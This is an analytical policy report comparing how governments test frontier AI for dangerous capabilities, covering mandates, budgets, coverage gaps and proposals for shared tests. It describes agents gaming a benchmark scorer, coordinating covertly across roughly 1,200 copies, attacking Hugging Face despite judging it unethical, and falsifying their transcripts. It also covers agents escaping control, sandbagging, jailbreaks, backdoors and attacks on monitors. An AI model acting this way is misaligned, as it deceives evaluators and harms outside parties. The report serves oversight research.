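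The centre's current mandate is less likely to explain the choice, because Scale signed the agreement four months before the centre became CAISI and took on a narrower remit. Even earlier, in October 2024, the institute had asked the public for information on the safe development of chemical and biological AI models, according to CAIP's *Comment on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024). The staff may already have had this priority before it was written into the mandate.

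A shortage of good tests may also have favoured chemistry, because developers can measure chemical knowledge with WMDP-Chem, a public set of 408 multiple-choice questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as "standardized and publicly accessible" and reports scores between 58.6% and 78.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The four models in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) scored between 64.6% and 76.5%. WMDP-Chem is convenient, but it tests a model's knowledge rather than its ability to help someone with a task.

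The government put effort into a new chemistry test when using WMDP-Chem would have been easier, which suggests that it cared about the subject. But the mandate also names hacking and biology, so it doesn't explain why chemistry came first. The most likely reason is that hacking and biology already had better tests.

### The joint tests of 2024

In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested two American models shortly before release. They tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Their tests of OpenAI's o1 covered the same subjects except safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), probably because the early version they received lacked some of the protections planned for the public one.

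Each institute ran its own tests. The American institute relied on existing benchmarks in every subject: LAB-Bench for biology, Cybench for hacking, MLAgentBench for AI development and HarmBench for safeguards. The British institute built more of its own material, including 32 of the 47 hacking challenges it gave to o1.

The choice of test tasks affected the findings. On the 40 Cybench tasks, o1 did better than every model the Americans compared it with. It solved 45% of them at least once in ten attempts, while the next best model solved 35%. On the British challenges, o1 only matched the best comparison model at apprentice level, with 46%, and did worse on easier ones. An official who saw only the American result would have thought that o1 was a clear advance in hacking.

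In biology, the Americans chose LAB-Bench because it tests practical research tasks and has scores from human experts for comparison. Models were already close to experts on many tests of textbook knowledge. Without tools, Claude scored well below the experts in every category except reading tables from research papers. With tools, it scored higher than they did on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The British institute withheld its biology findings.

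These subjects only partly match the official priorities. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had singled out chemical weapons, nuclear weapons and evading control, but the joint tests had no section on any of them. The tests did cover AI development, which the order had not singled out. The institutes had only a limited period with each model before its release, so they had good reason to choose subjects with tests that were ready to run.

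### Tests before and after the new mandates

Comparing the two institutes' published work before and after the changes of mandate in 2025 shows how much the tests changed.

| Subject | Joint tests, late 2024 | US assessments, September 2025 to September 2026 | UK work after February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Both models | Every model | Continued |
| Biology | US results published, UK results withheld | Safeguards of GLM-5.2 only | Comparison with experts |
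| Chemistry | None | None from the centre, DualChem from Scale | Comparison with experts |
| Software and AI development | Both models | Software engineering only | Software tasks, as a sign of autonomy |
| Safeguards | Claude only | DeepSeek models in 2025, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in 2026 | Continued |
| Foreign influence | None | DeepSeek models and Kimi K2 Thinking, both in 2025 | None |
| Fraud | None | None | New framework in 2026 |
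| Unsanctioned action | None | None | New tests |

The American tests changed more, and in one case the government explained why. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* says the evaluation responded to the AI Action Plan, which had directed the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. The testers compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Besides capability, security and political slant, they measured cost and downloads. Testers concerned only with catastrophic harm would have little reason to count downloads, but the centre has a duty to assess the adoption of foreign AI.

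CAISI continued this work with Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model. In late 2025, the centre found that the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points on average when asked questions in Chinese, compared with 7% in English. A month after its release, the model had only a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had at the same point.

The 2026 assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 included no test of political slant. The mandate can explain why the centre started testing for slant but not why it stopped, because the NIST text still lists foreign influence among its duties. Faster progress in hacking may have taken up the small staff's time. ABC News also reports that people had left the centre.

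American reports also no longer measure biological capability or AI development separately. The mandate doesn't mention AI development, so that omission is unsurprising, but it does name biology, which makes the other omission harder to explain. But the 2024 reports covered American models, and the later ones cover Chinese models. CAISI could still be testing American models for both capabilities under its private agreements, in which case only what it publishes has changed.

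Britain's tests and its list of dangers both changed less. By May 2024 the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, had tested models for cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities, and had attacked their safeguards. In February 2025 it gave almost the same list.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 kept to these subjects. It found that models outperformed PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work. The models also completed hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023.

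The British announcement most clearly led to new work on crime and the end of work on bias. But in September 2025 AISI still published a study of whether chatbots inform or misinform voters, a subject closer to its 2023 concern with democracy than to the security risks in the announcement.

The country that changed its mandate more also changed its published tests more, as one would expect if mandates influence testing. But two countries are a small sample, and the American centre changed which models it reported on at about the same time.

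Tests of escape and replication allow a better comparison. AISI has introduced benchmarks for both, and the CAISI report on GLM-5.2 shows that the American centre already runs some of its evaluations in AISI's Inspect software. CAISI could probably adopt such a test with much less work than building its own, and could easily run it on Chinese open models. Yet none of its published assessments includes one. Its mandate, which doesn't name loss of control, explains this better than a lack of available tests or models.

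### Developers' safety frameworks

AI companies also publish safety frameworks that describe which dangerous capabilities they track and what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. According to Anthropic, every framework from a frontier developer refers to biological risk. Anthropic focused its early evaluations on biological weapons because the consequences of misuse could be so severe.

The safety frameworks of three leading AI companies overlapped heavily in 2025. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI systems that improve themselves. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and models that might undermine human control. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had thresholds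 for CBRN weapons and AI research that year, and kept cyber operations under review.

| Capability | In the three frameworks, 2025 | In the governments' lists |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | OpenAI and Google, under review at Anthropic | US, UK, EU and China |
| Biological and chemical | All three | US, UK, EU and China |
| Automation of AI research | All three | EU, and China as self-modification |
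| Manipulation | Google | UK and EU, and China as false information |
| Fraud | None as a tracked category | UK and China |
| Foreign influence | None | US |

This overlap could explain why governments so often test for hacking and biology. A testing body needs a company's cooperation to examine an unreleased model. A company that already tests for a danger would find it hard to dismiss that danger as irrelevant, and may have specialists who can discuss the results. Iyer (2024), in *From Safety to Innovation*, reports concern that the need for good relations with companies could give the industry too much influence over the institutes.

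But officials and developers were working on the same problem at the same time, and they probably read much of the same research, so companies did not simply write the governments' lists. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, about six weeks before Executive Order 14110, and OpenAI published its first framework that December.

Automation of AI research is the best evidence against the idea that governments follow the frameworks. All three companies track it, but it is missing from CAISI's mandate and has no heading of its own in AISI's research agenda. The two institutes tested models on AI development in 2024 and have published little about it since. Conversely, governments have tested for fraud and foreign influence, although none of the three companies gives either its own category. The frameworks help explain why most governments test some of the same subjects, but not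 these differences.

### What the budgets can buy

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News. That puts AISI's budget at roughly $80 million. If each institute spent half its money on staff and a specialist cost $250,000 a year, including overheads, CAISI could employ 20 people and AISI about 160. The real numbers depend on salaries and computing costs, but the American centre would have to do all its testing, guidance and standards work with a team the size of one that AISI could assign to one or two subjects.

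Automated tests are cheap to repeat. In the joint assessment of Kimi K3, NIST allowed ten attempts at a simulated network attack, each using up to 100 million tokens. As a rough guide, the full billion tokens would cost $3,480 at DeepSeek V4 Pro's list price, which NIST gives as $3.48 per million output tokens. The real bill would be lower because most tokens in a long task are cheaper input tokens. The strongest closed models may cost several times as much, but even $20,000 is a small part of CAISI's budget. Building the simulated network takes skilled people much longer than running the test, but an institute can reuse it for the next model.

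Uplift trials need new participants for every model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use In Silico Biology Tasks* gave people up to 13 hours for its longest tasks. It found that novices with language models beat novices with only the internet, and sometimes beat experts. If an institute paid 100 people $40 an hour for a 13-hour task, wages would come to $52,000. The institute would also need to recruit and supervise them, write safe tasks and pay experts to grade the answers. A trial in a real laboratory would cost much more than this computer-based one.

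This difference in cost fits CAISSI's record. Its mandate names both hacking and biology, but it publishes capability results only for hacking. The difference also fits AISI's ability to pay for a persuasion study with tens of thousands of participants.

Money explains less about why an institute picks one cheap test over another. Questions about party narratives and tests of sandbox escape both cost far less than laboratory trials, and the two countries made opposite choices between them. Priorities also partly determine the budget. Congress and the White House could give CAISSI more money, and ABC News reports that OpenAI was among those asking them to.

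### When test results change the priorities

Test results can also change what a government worries about, which makes it harder to tell whether priorities shape the tests or the tests shape priorities. This influence of test results is well documented in Britain, in the ministers' April 2026 letter to businesses and the prime minister's November warning.

In the United States, the evidence is mostly about timing. The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its evaluation of Mythos Preview between 23 March and 20 April 2026 and its evaluation of GPT-5.5 around the start of May, judging by where they appear in its list of posts. Later in May, it reported that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling faster than before. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary government tests of hacking ability, on 2 June.

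All three publications appeared within about ten weeks of the order, so they could have influenced it, but the dates don't show that they did. American officials could have learned the same things from their own tests or directly from Anthropic and OpenAI. AI's rapid progress in hacking could have led to both the alarming results and the order, even if nobody in the White House had read AISI's work. Showing that the results caused the order would require drafts, briefing papers or testimony from the people who wrote it.

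The British results could explain only the order's timing and urgency, because cybersecurity was already a testing priority before Mythos. CAISI's priorities had included it since 2025, and the 2024 joint tests had included hacking.

The incidents of summer 2026, in which AI systems reportedly escaped their makers' control, changed the politics more visibly than the tests. In September, President Trump asked leading companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, ABC News reports. He also asked his science advisers for a report on risks. But CAISSI's mandate still doesn't name loss of control.

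This feedback can entrench an early choice. An institute that runs mostly hacking tests will mostly discover progress in hacking, which gives ministers a reason to ask for more of them. Progress in an area nobody measures will produce no such evidence until something goes wrong.

### How much do priorities explain?

In the United States, the mandate seems to limit which dangers the centre tests for more than it ranks them. Since June 2025, every danger covered in the centre's published assessments has been one that the mandate names or clearly includes. But the centre has published no test for some dangers the mandate names, such as chemical weapons and backdoors. Within the mandate's limits, cost, access and the availability of ready-made tests probably affect what the centre measures, and how well, more than the mandate does.

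British ministers set looser limits. Except on crime and bias, AISI's researchers seem to have had more influence over its programme than ministers did. AISI's larger budget makes that freedom more useful, because the institute can add a subject without dropping another.

Priorities therefore explain much of the difference between the two countries' tests, especially one country's focus on Chinese models and foreign influence and the other's on fraud. They explain much less of what the tests have in common. Hacking would probably come first under almost any plausible list of priorities, because it is a serious danger that every large government names and one of the easiest to score.

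Dated planning records would be the most useful evidence on this question. A memo showing when officials chose chemistry for DualChem, and what they rejected, would show whether they chose it mainly because of the mandate, an older interest or the lack of a good test. A list of the subjects CAISSI tests on American models, even without the scores, would show whether biology testing has really fallen behind or has only become secret.

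Changes in funding and mandates could also help distinguish between the explanations, if they happen separately. If Congress gave CAISI a much larger budget under the same mandate and the centre began running biological uplift trials, cost would probably have been the main obstacle. If the government added loss of control to the mandate without adding money, and tests of escape soon followed, the lack of a written priority had probably been holding them back. Britain offers little such evidence in 2027, because its prime minister's new concern about AI that develops itself came at almost the same time as new funding for tests.

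## Which dangerous capabilities does no government test well?

No government has published a test of what hundreds of AI agents can do together, although in July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents cooperated in breaking into another company. Governments have also published little testing of models that companies use only internally, the automation of AI research, specialised biological models and radiological weapons. Secret tests may cover some of these gaps, most likely radiological weapons, but other countries can't rely on results they never see.

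### The coverage table

Each cell shows only the furthest stage a government has reached among funding, testing and public reporting, which normally happen in that order. It also shows whether the government has named the capability and whether it requires developers to test for it. A mark in brackets covers only part of the capability. In the American column, "required" in brackets refers to California's SB 53, which requires large developers to assess a risk but lets them design the test.

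Where there is no public evidence of a test, the entry is "Unknown" if a government would probably keep such a test secret and "None found" if secrecy is a less likely explanation. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory counts as a public body in the Chinese column. The last column has no mark for naming because it combines institutes from several countries with different risk lists.

| Capability | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | China | Other institutes |
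|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Named, reported, (required) | Named, reported | Named, reported, required | Named, reported | Reported |
| Biological | Named, reported, (required) | Named, reported | Named, funded, required | Named, reported | Unknown |
| Chemical | Named, tested, (required) | Named, reported | Named, funded, required | Named, reported | Unknown |
| Radiological and nuclear | Named, (tested), (required) | Unknown | Named, funded, required | (Named) | Unknown |
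| Autonomous replication and evasion of oversight | (Required) | Named, reported | Named, funded, required | Named, reported | None found |
| Automation of AI research | Reported | Named, reported | Named, funded, required | Named, (reported) | None found |
| Unsanctioned action and deception | (Named), (required) | Named, reported | Named, funded, required | Named, reported | (Reported) |
| Manipulation | None found | Named, reported | Named, funded, required | Named, reported, (required) | None found |
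| Fraud and other crime | (Required) | Named, tested | (Named) | Named, (reported), (required) | Reported |
| Foreign influence and hidden backdoors | Named, (reported) | None found | (Required) | (Named), (required) | None found |
| Failures in languages other than English | (Reported) | (Reported) | None found | Named, (required) | Reported |

The US chemistry cell shows how the marks work. CAISSI's mandate names chemical weapons, and the table treats Scale AI, which ran the DualChem benchmark, as a contractor. But the government doesn't get the mark for reporting, because Scale published the scores itself.

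The European mark for hacking is generous, because the marks record whether a test exists and not how good it is. It is unclear whether the AI Office has evaluated any model under the AI Act, but in 2025 it ran two open models on public hacking benchmarks with Britain and Australia, and the Network published the results. That one exercise gets the same mark as AISI's years of work on hacking.

The table's entry for Britain on AI research is based on two documents. The 2023 mandate suggested tracking whether models could help create more powerful systems, and the AI Security Institute's trends report of December 2025 charts models' performance on simplified AI research and development tasks.

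Some of the marks are also old. The United States earned its marks for reporting on biology and AI research with tests from late 2024, and the Chinese results on biology and chemistry date from mid-2025. Models have improved so much since then that these results are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

### Five kinds of gap

A danger can be missing from every government's list. Each of the eleven capabilities in the table is on at least one list, but only because the table's categories came from lists and official tests. Such a gap therefore shows up only when something happens that the categories don't describe, as it did at OpenAI in July.

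Governments also name dangers without testing for them. American and Chinese documents both mention hidden backdoors, but neither government has published results from searching for them in a finished model. This gap is more worrying because AISI's 2025 work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested that attackers could plant backdoors more easily than researchers had believed. The European Union names seven capabilities, funds work on them and requires developers to assess them, but there is no public sign that the AI Office has tested a model for any of them.

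When only one government tests for a danger, nobody can compare its result with another government's. Only the United States has published tests of Chinese political slant, and only Britain has introduced a benchmark for escaping from a sandbox. For hacking, AISI and CAISI both estimated how far GLM-5.2 trailed the best models, so outsiders could compare the two estimates.

Secret tests can protect the country that runs them without helping anyone else. The US Department of Energy's nuclear work is secret, as are most of CAISI's results on American models. CAISI still publishes methods, including NIST's November draft on measuring uplift, but other governments can't learn from a method which models are dangerous. Secrecy can also be partial. AISI shares its findings on chemical and biological risks with leading AI companies, British officials and allied governments, according to *Can AI coding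 agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (AISI, 2026). A government outside that group can't tell whether it needs to run the same tests.

Finally, a test may cover only some models or languages. CAISI's only biology test of 2026 examined the safeguards of a Chinese open-weight model. Most of AISI's published work is in English, but attackers can switch languages. AISI warns that a more capable model may be easier to attack if it understands a language or code that the weaker model monitoring it does not. An evaluator who tested both models only in English would miss this weakness.

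### Automation of AI research

AI companies already have models that write software and run experiments. If these models did most AI research, AI could advance too fast for anyone to test each new model properly. Leading developers, the EU's Code and Britain's prime minister have all named this danger.

The existing tests measure performance on separate tasks. AISI's category of "autonomy skills" includes simplified research tasks, self-replication, and the more basic skills that both require. In 2024 it also paid the research group Epoch AI to interview AI researchers about how their work might be automated and how to evaluate that automation. CAISI has published nothing on this since its joint tests with Britain that year, and the similarly named Shanghai tests measure something else.

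Scores on separate tasks don't measure how much faster a laboratory would work. If agents did 80% of a project's hours of work almost instantly, and people took as long as before on the rest, the project would take about a fifth of the time. If agents did 95%, it would take about a twentieth. The last few tasks, such as deciding which experiment is worth running, therefore greatly affect the total time, and they are also the hardest to turn into an automatically graded test.

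A government could learn more by measuring how models affect the work of real research teams, as uplift trials do with novices. It would need a developer's records of how staff spend their time and use computing power, and probably some trials in which part of the staff work without the latest model. Companies have little reason to slow down their own researchers for such trials. No government appears to have obtained this data, although the AI Office could try to get it.

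### Models inside companies

Most government tests happen shortly before a model's release or after it. By then a company may already have used the model for months to write code, run evaluations or help train its successor.

The UK government has come closest to testing what happens in this period. In July 2026 AISI described how its red team attacks the monitors that AI companies use internally to watch their agents. Such a test can show that a monitor would miss sabotage, but finding out how often the company's agents attempt it would require reading records of their real work.

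Three outside researchers did so in August, when Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. It did not pay them, but it could redact any non-public information from their report except the general terms of their work. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. The AI Office has this sort of access in mind for embedded evaluators, but OpenAI granted it voluntarily and after the attack.

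### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI started a set of experiments with ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, including some built on an unreleased internal model. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains that each agent was supposed to work in isolation. But OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and some of those agents looked for a way to cheat. While looking, they found traces of other agents and set up a message board on an internal system.

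Roughly 1,200 agents used the main board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They were mostly trying to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked, so that they could make impossible tasks appear solved. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined in anyway because it would help the group.

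A few agents organised much of the work. One of them issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work traceable to it. Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would be useful to the others. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

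Evaluators often score agents by how many tasks a model solves at least once in several attempts, and they treat each attempt as independent. This is a serious problem if the attempts can communicate, because the tenth can begin where the ninth stopped. A model that fails a task in ten isolated runs might solve it easily when its copies work together, so a low score is weak evidence of what many copies could do in a company's systems.

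At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' data also showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some successfully falsified actions, all on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, not the human staff. But evaluators now read transcripts because pass rates can hide cheating, and they can't rely on a transcript that the agent could change.

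All four large governments had named hacking before July. AISI's research agenda, the EU's Code and Chinese documents also listed deception or evasion of oversight, and California's law covered models that evade their developer's control. None of these lists had a separate category for coordination among large numbers of agents. The closest match was a 2025 test by the Shanghai AI Laboratory of whether several agents would collude in fraud.

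Public tests had also measured parts of what happened. AISI had introduced its sandbox benchmark in March and shown in April how much an agent could learn about the system it was running on. Both would have been good reasons for OpenAI to doubt that its agents were isolated. But no public government test had put many agents in a shared environment to see whether they began to cooperate.

The official American response again focused on hacking. Weeks after the breaches, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing American models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc. Such tests are useful, but OpenAI already knew its models were good at attacking networks and was measuring that skill when the agents got out. Nobody had measured how the agents would behave as a group.

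Such a test would be feasible. An evaluator could give tasks to 50 agents in separate sandboxes with a weak connection between them, then compare their results with those of 50 isolated agents. The difference would show how much the group adds. Simulated targets would keep outsiders safe. The comparison would take 100 runs, and a larger group might behave differently.

### Specialised biological models

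Biologists increasingly use AI models built for one purpose, such as predicting protein structures or designing molecules. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes these models as usually smaller than chatbots and typically released with open weights. They are therefore cheap to train, easy to modify and hard to withdraw.

Many government tests leave out specialized AI models. The EU's rules on systemic risk apply only to general-purpose models, and the American framework covers only hacking. Even the AI Security Institute says it primarily evaluates general-purpose language models, although it has started to look beyond them.

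AISI's two studies of October 2026, on rebuilding biological tools and on filtering training data, cover ways to limit access to dangerous abilities in these models. For the first, AISI worked with SecureBio to build an evaluation called ReproBAIT. Both studies help judge safeguards, but neither measures how much a specialised model would add to what an attacker can already do.

Specialised models combined with general ones deserve more attention. A powerful biological tool may be difficult to use, but a coding agent can install it, run it and explain the output. Testing the two separately could make them look less dangerous than they are together. No government has published a test of such a combination for weapons risks, though in this field that is weak evidence that none has run one.

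### Chemical and radiological threats

Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, argue that AI safety work concentrates too heavily on a lone terrorist who makes a pandemic virus. They point out that chemical weapons, improvised explosives and biological agents that don't spread between people all involve different technical steps. A test about viruses is therefore a poor substitute for tests of the others. They also think that states and organised groups receive too little attention, and that a person who asks a model about a chemical attack may be rehearsing for a biological one.

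They mainly criticise companies, some of which publish tests on pandemics but give no details for chemicals or explosives. Evidence from Britain supports this criticism. The AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart and found that an expert needed about 10 minutes to achieve a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one and more than seven hours on the other. It often found attacks much easier outside biology, evidently because developers had built their strongest defences against the misuse they expected to do the most harm.

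Governments have good reason to rank pandemics first, because a chemical attack can't spread from person to person. But a lower ranking doesn't justify leaving chemistry untested. Governments have made some progress through AISI's tests and, since Hersman and Nelson wrote, through DualChem. Chemistry is no longer the least tested part of the weapons category, but no government has yet published a trial of how much a model helps a person with realistic chemical work.

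Governments test much less for explosives and radiological weapons. America's AI Action Plan mentions explosives, but no government has published a test for them. Most lists include radiological weapons only as part of CBRN, and evaluators who test only for biology can still report that they work on "CBRN risk". The EU's contractors are supposed to cover all four CBRN categories, but they have described their plans for biology in the most detail. American agencies may have tested for radiological risks in secret, since an earlier government taskforce's remit included them.

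### Cryptographic weaknesses

The newest check on the lists came on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they existed before any AI found them. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The companies have not named the affected algorithms or described how they found the weaknesses.

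Breaking encryption falls within cyber offence, which every large government names as a risk. In June, President Trump's Executive Order 14412 called for a faster move to post-quantum encryption, as the NSA and two other agencies noted in a joint statement on 2 December. A government can make that move without testing any AI model, so the order is better evidence of concern about cryptography than of a plan to measure AI's ability to break it.

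The public tests were not designed to detect whether a model can find cryptographic flaws that no mathematician has noticed. AISI has said that its cyber tests include getting past cryptographic checks, and capture-the-flag competitions often contain puzzles about codes, but whoever sets such a puzzle plants the weakness and knows the answer. Finding an unknown flaw is a different skill, and evaluators can't prepare an answer key for it. They could give a model systems that experts believe to be secure and have cryptographers check whatever it finds, but most runs would produce nothing and the few successes would be dangerous to publish.

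Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had given a public warning four months earlier, in July. It described how Claude Mythos Preview was used to find improved attacks on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use, but any testing institute could have concluded that its cyber suite should now cover original cryptography research. It is not known whether one did so in secret. The NSA would have been the obvious candidate, since it was building a classified benchmark at the time.

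Secrecy has a clear purpose here, because a published method could help criminals before banks and governments have changed their systems. But it also leaves other experts to guess from fragments. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, writes that academic cryptographers have mostly stayed silent about the undisclosed work and that, as he understands it, those who know the details are sworn to secrecy. A foreign testing body also lacks those details, so it can't check whether its own tests would have found the weaknesses or whether another model on sale in its country could find them too.

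### Do developers' own tests fill the gaps?

Companies know their models best and can test them first, so governments could leave much of the work to them. The cryptography findings are the best argument for this. Both companies looked for a dangerous ability before release, found it, told the US government and began to strengthen their safeguards. Anthropic says such testing gives defenders time to act, and it apparently did in this case.

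The attack on Hugging Face is the best argument against it. OpenAI was testing for a danger it already recognised, and the test harmed another company. Developers' tests also leave weaknesses in their safeguards. The AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, including systems from companies that had worked hard on their defences. The developers' own staff had either missed these weaknesses or not yet repaired them.

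Governments that leave the work to companies also need a way to check that they do it. ABC News reports that the Trump administration hasn't said how it will monitor developers' compliance with September's voluntary pact. The EU's Code gives the AI Office more to check, but the office has few people to do it. Without independent results, a government that hears nothing from a company can't tell whether the company's model is safe or its tests were poor.

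The argument is more promising if governments divide the work. Britain could concentrate on replication and biology, the United States on hacking and Chinese models, and Singapore and its partners on languages and fraud. Each would build deeper expertise, and small institutes wouldn't have to pay for eleven kinds of test. AISI has signed cooperation agreements with Australia and Germany, so parts of this arrangement may already be in place.

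Dividing the testing among governments works only if the partners share results quickly and can rely on one another. In September the White House asked companies to withhold new models from AISI, which showed that a political decision can interrupt the arrangement, even if only briefly. A tester may also have to stop for its own reasons. Britain paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its agents attacked outsiders during a July test. AISI could resume most of its evaluation work only around the start of October, once it had tightened internet access and begun to monitor tests as they ran, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). CAISSI published its cyber assessment of GLM-5.3 during the pause. If the United States had left cyber testing to Britain, there might have been no government assessment of that model for weeks.

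Secret tests also keep partners from dividing the work, since they don't know what the others have done. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a partial remedy for America's classified cyber benchmark. Federally funded research centres with security clearance, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would assess models independently, and government agencies would keep the final decision. These centres don't depend on AI developers for money and could catch the NSA's mistakes without making secrets public. But an extra assessor would take more time and money, and foreign governments would still have to trust a result they couldn't read.

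### Shared blind spots

Several testers are safer than one only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three institutes each test a model for the same dangerous capability, and each has a 30% chance of missing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If they all use the same flawed method, so that each misses it whenever the others do, the chance is still 30%.

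Most real cases would fall somewhere in between. Let *c* be the chance that the capability lies in a blind spot all three institutes share. If it lies outside any shared blind spot, let *q* be each institute's chance of missing it for its own reasons. Each institute's total chance of missing it is *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*, which stays at 30% in every row below. The chance that all three miss it is *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*³.

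| Chance of a shared blind spot | Each institute's separate chance of a miss | Chance that all three miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 22% | 11% |
| 20% | 12.5% | 20% |
| 30% | 0% | 30% |

Even a modest shared blind spot removes most of the benefit of having three testers. Adding more institutes hardly helps, because with a 10% shared blind spot, the chance that they all miss a capability cannot fall below 10%.

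On the same numbers, the case for dividing the work is less simple. If each institute specialised in one capability, every capability would have a single tester, who would have to miss it less than 2.7% of the time to match three independent ones. But if a shared blind spot made all three miss the capability at least 20% of the time, a specialist who missed it 15% of the time would do better. Specialising is therefore most attractive when general testers copy one another, provided the specialist spends the extra effort on finding new methods.

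Government testers share methods. AISI, CAISSI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have all used the Inspect software, and several institutes have run the same public hacking benchmarks. This makes results easier to compare, but a fault in a shared tool could affect everyone who uses it. AISI says it also assesses models against developers' own risk thresholds. If a company has set its threshold for the wrong danger, a government that adopts it will repeat the mistake.

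Tight limits on elicitation probably also lead governments to underestimate dangerous capabilities. When the institute spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions of an agent built on one model, the agent's score on its cyber development tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. To reach a 25% success rate, the improved agent needed only about 13% of the tokens the old one used. An attacker might spend much longer than two weeks on such improvements. If every government tests with a basic set-up and a small budget, their results will agree but all be too low.

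Deliberate underperformance could cause the widest failure across institutes, because a model that hid a skill from one could hide it from all of them. By late 2025, the institute had confirmed that models can subtly underperform when told to, but it had not caught one doing so unprompted during a test. Its detection methods were less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task than on small models, partly because they confused deliberate failures with genuine mistakes. Three institutes using those methods could all wrongly conclude that a model lacked a dangerous skill.

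## What could a minimal shared set of tests contain?

Governments and AI companies repeatedly called for common tests of advanced AI in the second half of 2026, but none of the main proposals lists the tests. A short first list could cover hacking, help with biological and chemical weapons, self-replication and evasion of oversight, and unauthorized actions. Governments could share most of the hacking and replication tasks openly. They would have to keep their weapons questions secret from one another and still find a way to compare scores.

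### Published proposals

Just before the Network's first meeting in November 2024, Adan, Guest and Araujo set out some of the most detailed ideas in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. They identified several things that members could share at little risk, including evaluation software, definitions of an AI incident, and standards for which models to test and for what. They also wanted members to share some results, so that an institute without access to a model could still learn what others had found. But they warned that companies might be less willing to work with an institute that passed on its findings. They also thought that methods for national security tests might have to stay among governments that already share intelligence.

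They hoped the Network would develop shared expectations about safety thresholds, but thought it should leave aside the question of how much risk is acceptable, which they considered more a matter of values than of evidence. Institutes could then agree on which score indicates expert-level help with chemistry, while each government decided what to do about a model that reached it. On mutual recognition, where one government accepts another's test result instead of repeating the test, they said only that common procedures would make it easier for companies to work with evaluators in different countries.

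At the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, OpenAI head Sam Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic head Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and adding evaluation systems that would let states assess frontier models. Both companies would benefit from a common standard because it would be cheaper to meet than ten national ones and would also apply to their competitors.

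The Paris Call, which President Macron launched on 9 November, is the closest any group of governments has come to naming the subjects of a shared set of tests. Its text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), commits signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyber and CBRN misuse, growing autonomy and loss of control. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold benchmarking tools, red-teaming protocols and test results. The text sets no date for any of this and, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, no shared risk limits.

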